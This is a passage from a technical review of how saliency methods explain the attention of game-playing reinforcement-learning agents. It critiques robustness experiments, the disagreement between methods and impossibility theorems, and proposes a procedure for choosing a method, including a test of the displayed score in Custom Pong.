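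This makes it less likely that the link between brick share and robustness is an accident of comparing very different algorithms. DQN's outputs, for example, mean the same thing at every buffer size. However, each size had only three agents, and the buffer could affect saliency and robustness separately. A larger buffer might make agents more sensitive to any change on the screen, so the control with the score and the wall would be worth repeating at each buffer size.

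The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and Beylier and colleagues suspect that other factors contribute to its sensitivity to the bricks. The buffer therefore explains at most part of the difference between the algorithms.

### Making the agent choose a ball

For Custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues designed a test in which the agent can hit only one of two balls, because both reach its side of the screen at the same moment and are farther apart than the paddle is long. Twenty agents from each version of the game faced 100 such trials, and on average they more often hit the ball that had more saliency. Agents from the distractor version still sometimes hit the second ball, which had some of their saliency even though it never earned a reward.

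Those hits were mistakes, because in the distractor version an agent that goes for the second ball misses the first and loses a point. In the dual version, it makes sense for the agent to prefer the second ball, because it earns a point each time it hits that ball but earns one for returning the first ball only if the opponent then misses it.

The test links saliency to choices, but much of the link comes from comparing versions of the game with different rewards. The rewards could shape both the choices and the saliency, even if saliency doesn't reliably predict any one agent's choices. A stricter test would check whether, among agents trained on the same version, those with more saliency on the second ball also hit it more often.

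Beylier and colleagues also write that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences. But the colour-swap experiment they cite measured the attention profiles of newly trained agents, not their choices in the two-ball test. The experiment doesn't show how a trained agent tells the balls apart. The agent could be using their slightly different brightness, or the opponent's paddle, which follows the first ball. Swapping the colours after training would help to separate these possibilities, because an agent that then switched balls was probably using brightness.

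The two-ball test is also relevant to a disagreement between saliency methods over the agent's displayed score, which has a larger share of the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation profiles than of the LRP profile. In their 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues repeated the test with 50 agents from the dual version under all 861 combinations of displayed scores, using the same 100 trajectories for each combination. The displayed scores influenced which ball the agents chose. One group mostly hit the first ball until their own score came close to 40, then tended to choose the second (the game ends at 41). In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's score was below or above 10.

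So at least some of the saliency on the scores is justified. But the researchers standardised each agent's results before grouping the agents, so we can't tell whether a typical agent changed its choice in 2% of trials or in 40%. LRP also gives the scores some saliency. The experiment therefore rules out only a profile with none, and can't show whether LRP gives the scores too little or the other methods give them too much.

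### Moving the buttons

In the task where a simulated arm presses one of four coloured buttons, the buttons normally stay in the same place, so an agent can see on the display which colour to press and then reach for the button from memory, using the arm's joint angles and forces. Beylier and colleagues found more saliency on information about the arm than on the visual input, which suggested that their agents did this. When the researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, LRP put more saliency on the buttons.

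This experiment changes how the agents are trained, and it tests something different from recolouring the bricks. It shows that agents that need to see the buttons have more saliency on them, which supports the method. But the agents trained with fixed buttons never had to press moved buttons, so the claim that they rely on memory remains untested. The direct test would be to move the buttons for those agents and record where they press. An agent that relies on memory should press the old location.

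The two groups also differed greatly in skill, with an average score of 76.4 with fixed buttons and −4.5 with moving ones. The moving-button agents had not mastered their task, which could explain some of the difference in saliency. Earlier versions of the fixed-button agents, saved when their scores were still low, would make a useful comparison.

### When two methods disagree

SmoothGrad gives the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO agents than LRP, plain gradients and perturbation saliency do. The recolouring result is better evidence of which share is right than the agreement of three methods, which may have a fault in common. Recolouring hurt DQN agents but not A2C or PPO agents. If the A2C and PPO agents relied heavily on the bricks, recolouring would probably have hurt them too, so the result favours the lower brick share.

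How strongly it does so depends on how often an agent that relies on the bricks would tolerate the new colour. Suppose a researcher initially considers heavy and light reliance equally likely. They guess that an agent with light reliance would tolerate recolouring 95% of the time and an agent with heavy reliance 40% of the time. After seeing that the agent tolerates it, the probability of light reliance is

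$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.40} \approx 0.70$$

These numbers are invented, but the 40% is plausible. An agent might use the wall only to find gaps, which it could still see after the bricks are darkened, as long as the bricks contrast with the background. It could depend on the position of every brick but not on its colour. Recolouring leaves every brick in place, so it can't detect this reliance.

Both saliency results could be correct if A2C and PPO agents react to SmoothGrad's noise on the wall but tolerate a uniform change in colour. SmoothGrad's brick share would then not measure what the agents use in normal play.

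The collapse of the DQN agents isn't conclusive either, because it may come from the unfamiliar brightness of the bricks. Suppose an agent moves left or right according to two Q-values,

$$Q(\text{left}) = L + b, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = R + 0.5\,b + 0.4$$

where L and R depend on the ball and b is the brightness of the bricks. During training b is always 0.8, so the bricks add 0.8 to both values and the agent simply follows the ball. If the researcher changes b to 0.2, the bricks add 0.2 to the left and 0.5 to the right. The agent now moves right unless L is more than 0.3 higher than R. It could lose most of its games, although it never used the bricks to decide where to go.

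A gradient map of this agent would correctly mark the bricks, because the agent's outputs depend on their brightness. But "relies on the bricks" can mean either that changing the bricks would disrupt the agent or that the agent gets useful information from them. Recolouring supports the first meaning for DQN. This is enough evidence to expect the agent to fail on a screen with different colours, but not to conclude that it plans its shots around the wall.

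A stronger test would change several things about the same object:

- Brightness, in small steps. An agent that fails only at extreme values probably has a problem with unfamiliar frames. If its score already falls after a slight change, that explanation is less likely.
- Position. Shifting a gap in the wall keeps the brightness familiar, and one can then record whether the agent's shots follow the gap.
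- Presence. Removing bricks in patterns that occur in normal play tests whether the agent responds to which bricks are left. The score needs adjusting here, since fewer bricks also mean fewer points to win.
- The ball and the paddle, with changes of similar strength. This would show whether A2C and PPO agents are robust in general or only to changes in the bricks.

It would also help to compute all four profiles for the tested agents. A researcher could then check which method best predicts the drop in reward among agents trained with the same algorithm. If SmoothGrad's higher brick shares were associated with larger drops among A2C agents, the case for the lower figure would be much weaker.

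## Whether one method can be best, and how to select one for a given question

A researcher can test a claim about the bricks by changing the game, but usually needs a saliency method to arrive at the claim. General results about saliency methods, none of them specific to agents, suggest that no one method is best for every agent and every question. They also give some guidance on which methods suit which questions.

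### What people do when methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods could not be compared directly, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

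The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Pairwise rank agreement, the fraction of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order, suits attention profiles best. For the made-up agent with a ball, a paddle and bricks, gradient saliency and the w² rule agree on all three pairs, although their shares for the ball are 21 points apart. Gradient saliency and the perturbation score agree on only two pairs, because one ranks the ball first and the other ranks the paddle first.

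Another of the six measures, the overlap between two methods' top features, is misleading when there are few features in total. Krishna and colleagues computed it for the top five of seven features in data about criminal defendants. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so the overlap can't fall below 60%, and random rankings would average 71%. An attention profile with only five or six objects has the same problem.

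Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular data, news text and photographs, and found that the methods often disagreed on all three. On the tabular data, gradient saliency consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A researcher who checks a gradient profile against SmoothGrad therefore learns little if they agree.

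On photographs, LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 with KernelSHAP, a related method that weights the combinations of image patches differently. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The gap might arise because methods agree better about large regions than about pixels, which would be good news for attention profiles, or because LIME and KernelSHAP are much more alike than the other two methods are. This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

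In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants favoured KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons depends on whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

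Twelve of the paper's 14 respondents (86%) described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. The sample is small, so the true percentage could be quite different. Researchers who study agents also choose a method partly on practical grounds. Beylier and colleagues preferred LRP because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps.

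One can also try to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something to control during training. This might be useful for a new model, but not for studying an existing agent, because retraining would produce a different agent.

### Why no method is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement by treating saliency methods as approximations. A method replaces a complicated network f with a simple model g that behaves similarly near the current input x₀. The best simple model is

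$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where ξ is a random change to the input, Z is the distribution of such changes (the neighbourhood), G is the set of simple models allowed, and ℓ measures how far f and g differ. Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods fit this description, with a linear g. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches the gradients of f and g. Gradient saliency does the same with noise that shrinks towards zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and match the outputs.

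Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any simple model in G can achieve when approximating f. Every model in G, including the given explanation, therefore has at least this error at some input, and choosing a neighbourhood that contains that input proves the theorem.

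The saturated ball, whose effect levels off at a brightness of 0.1, is an example where no single slope correctly predicts the effects of both brightening the ball slightly and erasing it. At its current brightness of 0.2, a slope of 0 correctly predicts that brightening the ball slightly has no effect, but it also predicts no effect from erasing the ball, which actually lowers the output by 0.6. A slope of 3 correctly predicts that drop, but it also predicts that raising the brightness by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, when it adds nothing.

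The theorem has limited consequences for choosing a method. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails might consist of screens that the game never produces, and the theorem doesn't apply if f is itself one of the simple models. Some methods can still be better than others for a particular question, because the formula defines a best explanation once a researcher has specified the changes of interest and the measure of error.

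Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. On the made-up agent, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad pass this test because they return the weights 3, 1 and 0.5. Switching inputs off fails because it returns 0.6, 1 and 0.5, which are the weights multiplied by the current brightness. Based on this criterion, Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad or gradients for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for inputs that are either on or off.

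A game frame could count as continuous or discrete, because pixels have many possible brightness levels but a brick is either there or not. The criterion also seems too strict, because 0.6, 1 and 0.5 are the right values if the question is what each object adds to the output in this frame. The framework can't rank LRP, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM against the other methods, because LRP is not among the eight methods and the other two don't fit the framework.

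When Han and colleagues compared methods on a model that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, the best methods depended on the choice of neighbourhood. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect on the output if the method is good. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and gradient saliency did best. The deletion and insertion tests on agents have the same weakness, because their results can also depend on how the input is changed.

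### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more specific limit. It concerns methods with two properties that many people consider desirable. A method Φ is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the current input x and the average output over a reference distribution μ:

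$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the output responds when feature j changes by at most δ, and has two possible responses in mind, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

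- The feature can vary beyond δ in both directions, and the reference distribution gives some probability to values in this wider range that are more than δ away from the current one.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either response within δ and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The conclusion is that, for any rule that decides between the two responses from the scores,

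$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity here is the lowest probability that the rule correctly keeps the first response, taken over all models that have that response. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule correctly switches to the second response, taken over all models that have the second. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can beat guessing in the worst case.

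An agent with one input, the brightness of a ball, illustrates the proof. The reference brightness is 0 and the current brightness is 0.2. In network A, the output rises with a slope of 3 and reaches 0.6. In network B, it rises to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.1 and then falls with a slope of −3, so it also reaches 0.6. A complete method must give the ball a score of 0.6 in both networks, even though making the ball slightly brighter raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

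Gradient saliency distinguishes these networks, since it gives 3 for one and −3 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The proof doesn't extend to large changes, such as removing the ball.

The worst case might never occur in trained networks, so they also looked at average cases. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong between 25 and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether the scores showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on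 images every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is worrying for saliency maps, but the experiment treated each pixel as a feature and sampled only ten of them. An attention profile adds up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, and the experiment did not test whether such sums are more informative. The theorem also covers only scores for one input, not comparisons between agents over many frames.

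It also doesn't cover the four methods of Beylier and colleagues. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and squared perturbation scores are not complete. LRP's relevance scores add up to the output, but the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 is not linear in the required sense. In the two-unit version of the made-up agent, the bricks add 0.5 to the output, but the rule gives them a relevance of 0.81. Not being covered doesn't make the rule safer, because it can also give relevance to bricks that have no effect on the output.

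How much a score reveals depends on what else the researcher knows about the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the network could be any polynomial, knowing its output and gradient at one input rules out no labels at any finite number of other inputs, because some polynomial fits them all. If the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, an explanation narrows down the possibilities. Nobody has established such bounds for most agents, so it is easier to follow Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question concretely and then run the model many times on changed inputs.

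### When a disagreement is informative

The impossibility theorem is about how little can be learned from certain scores. Sarpong and Commey misinterpret it as proof that methods must disagree. Their own principle is more useful here. It holds that a disagreement is informative only to the extent that the methods share four choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference value, the path between the reference and the input, and the distribution of perturbations.

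They recommend that a researcher first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same kind of features. The researcher should then compare the methods' reference values and definitions of absence, and estimate the error from using too few samples. The researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of these settings match and sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

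This protocol would prevent many false alarms, but the principle is too strong, because a disagreement between methods that measure different things can be informative if the researcher knows what each one measures. For the saturated ball, gradient saliency gives 0 and erasure gives 0.6. These methods share almost none of the four choices, yet the difference shows that the output responds to the ball's presence but does not respond to small changes in its brightness.

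Sarpong and Commey turn their argument into a ten-item checklist for publications, in three parts:

- The question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed, and the reference value.
- The method: the definition of absence or the perturbation, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method has, and the number of samples with their uncertainty.
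- The evidence: a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways the method can fail in this setting.

The item on processing covers signs, normalisation and smoothing. It would have required Beylier and colleagues to say how they combined the 512 derivatives for each pixel and how they scaled the maps, which would have made their profiles easier to compare.

The item on faithfulness is harder to satisfy because the measures of faithfulness are in doubt. Fresz and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which such measures partly contradicted each other. They borrow a distinction from psychological testing between a reliable test, which gives consistent results, and a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable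 measures. Because a measure must be reliable to be valid, the tool can help rule out erratic measures, but it can't show that a consistent one is valid.

### Shapley values and the three things to explain

Shapley values are a way of dividing a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. For an agent, the players can be the objects on the screen and the payoff the network's output. One adds the objects one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all n! possible orders:

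$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{earlier objects and } i) - v(\text{earlier objects}) \big]$$

Here v is the output when only the listed objects are present. Suppose the agent's output is the larger of a ball input and a paddle input, both equal to 1. Whichever object is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. Shapley values give a definite answer when two objects carry the same information, but that answer comes from a fairness rule rather than a discovery about the network.

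Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every combination of objects. With five objects, there are only 32 per frame, so the exact calculation is practical for attention profiles, though not for 28,224 separate pixels.

The result still depends on how absence is defined. Suppose a Custom Pong agent reads the first ball's height and ignores the opponent's paddle, which follows that ball. If "absent" means that an object's position is replaced with a random one, the ball gets all the credit. If it means averaging over all frames consistent with the remaining objects, the paddle gets half the credit, because its height reveals where the ball is. The first definition is better for finding out what the agent uses, but it produces frames in which the paddle and the ball don't match, which the agent may never have seen.

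Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour, outcome and prediction separately. For an A2C agent, behaviour means its action probabilities, the outcome is the return it receives, and the prediction is its estimate of that return. An object can affect one of these without affecting another. For example, the displayed score might change the agent's prediction but not its actions.

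The distinction between behaviour, outcomes and predictions is useful for every saliency method, not only Shapley values. The h-profile concerns behaviour because it starts from the policy, while the other three profiles of Beylier and colleagues mix behaviour with prediction. The experiment that recoloured the bricks tested an outcome.

### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines recommendations from several sources. Each step has some support, but the combination is a proposal that researchers may need to adapt.

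1. **State the output and the comparison of interest.** "Does agent A's policy depend on the bricks more than agent B's?" is specific enough, while "what does the agent look at?" is not. The checklist of Sarpong and Commey starts with the output, and Huber and colleagues found that different methods suited actions and state values. The question should also specify the kind of change, such as a small change in brightness or the removal of an object, because the theorem of Han and colleagues rules out a method that is best for all of them.

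2. **Fix the layer, signs, normalisation and inputs.** Every method should start from the same output or layer, and any weighting of hidden units should be the same for all. Sarpong and Commey's protocol requires this for the output and the features, and Beylier and colleagues already keep the frames fixed. Where signs can cancel, it is worth computing both signed and absolute versions.

3. **Drop methods that fail a suitable randomisation test on this agent.** Adebayo and colleagues provide the test, and Yona and Greenfeld explain why a game where everything on the screen matters may give a misleading result. For a claim about actions, the researcher should randomise the output layer, repeat this with several random networks and measure the change in the profile itself. A method that doesn't respond can't support the claim, but passing is no reason to prefer one method to another.

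4. **Run methods from at least two families.** Beylier and colleagues include a comparison across methods in their framework. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad should count as one family here, since Krishna and colleagues found that they agree so closely. Gradient saliency and the removal of whole objects would be a better pair, because one measures small changes and the other measures presence.

5. **Report which of level, rank and trend agree.** Level means the percentages, rank the order of the objects, and trend the direction of a change during training or between agents. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues already relied on rank more than on numerical scores, and the comparisons of Beylier and colleagues support treating the percentages as the least certain. If only the trend agrees, the researcher should claim only the trend.

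6. **Intervene where the methods disagree.** Atrey, Clary and Jensen argue for testing claims by changing the game, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs of the model for similar reasons. If two methods agree but the claim is important, an intervention is still worthwhile because both could be wrong.

Someone who runs every method before choosing the signs and layers can, even unintentionally, pick the settings that make the methods agree.

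### Applying it to the displayed score in Custom Pong

It is still unclear why gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency gave the agent's displayed score a larger share in Custom Pong than LRP did. The experiment proposed here is meant to find out, and it needs no new training because it can use the existing agents.

The question is how much the displayed score affects the policy and how much it affects the value estimate. The value estimate would be expected to depend on the score, because the game ends at 41 points and an agent with 40 points has little left to win. It is less obvious why the policy would depend on it.

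A researcher would compute all four profiles twice for each agent, once from the policy and once from the value estimate, using the same frames, signs and scaling. None of the methods would stop at the 512-unit layer, and LRP would keep the less relevant units. Randomising only the output layer would then be a fair test of all four methods, and the researcher would exclude any method whose profiles hardly changed.

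The intervention would redraw the displayed score in each frame without changing anything else. The new numbers should be scores that the agent has reached in its own games, so the digits look familiar. If an observation contains several frames, the score should change in all of them, or the network may react as if someone had just scored. For an original observation s and a changed one s′, the effects on the policy and on the value estimate are

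$$D_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big| \pi(a|s) - \pi(a|s') \big|, \qquad D_V = \big| V(s) - V(s') \big|$$

D_π is the amount of probability that moves between actions. If three actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new score changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, D_π is 0.1. D_V is easier to interpret when divided by the normal variation of V between frames. With 50 agents, 50 frames and 20 alternative scores, the test takes 50,000 runs of a small network, which is very little computation.

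The possible causes of the larger share lead to different predictions:

| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The value estimate uses the score, but the policy hardly does | The score has a larger share in the value profiles than in the policy profiles; D_V is clearly above zero and D_π is close to zero |
| The three methods count units that affect neither output | The extra share mostly disappears once all methods start from the outputs |
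| Saliency spreads from the agent's paddle to the score | The extra share occurs mainly in frames where the paddle is near the top wall |
| LRP misses part of what the policy uses | The gap between methods remains in the policy profiles, and D_π is clearly above zero |

More than one of these could be true. The predictions are also approximate, because D_π measures the effect of replacing one score with another, while a gradient measures the effect of slightly changing single pixels. For the same reason, D_π can't be converted into the correct percentage for the score.

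By comparing agents, the researcher can test the methods without knowing the correct percentage. Some agents trained on the same version of the game will probably react to the displayed score more than others. The researcher could use half the agents to choose the settings, then check on the other half which method's policy profile best predicts an agent's average D_π. If LRP predicts it best, that would be a reason to prefer LRP for questions about how the score affects these agents' actions. If gradient saliency does better, the larger share it gives the score would deserve more weight, even though LRP's maps are sharper.
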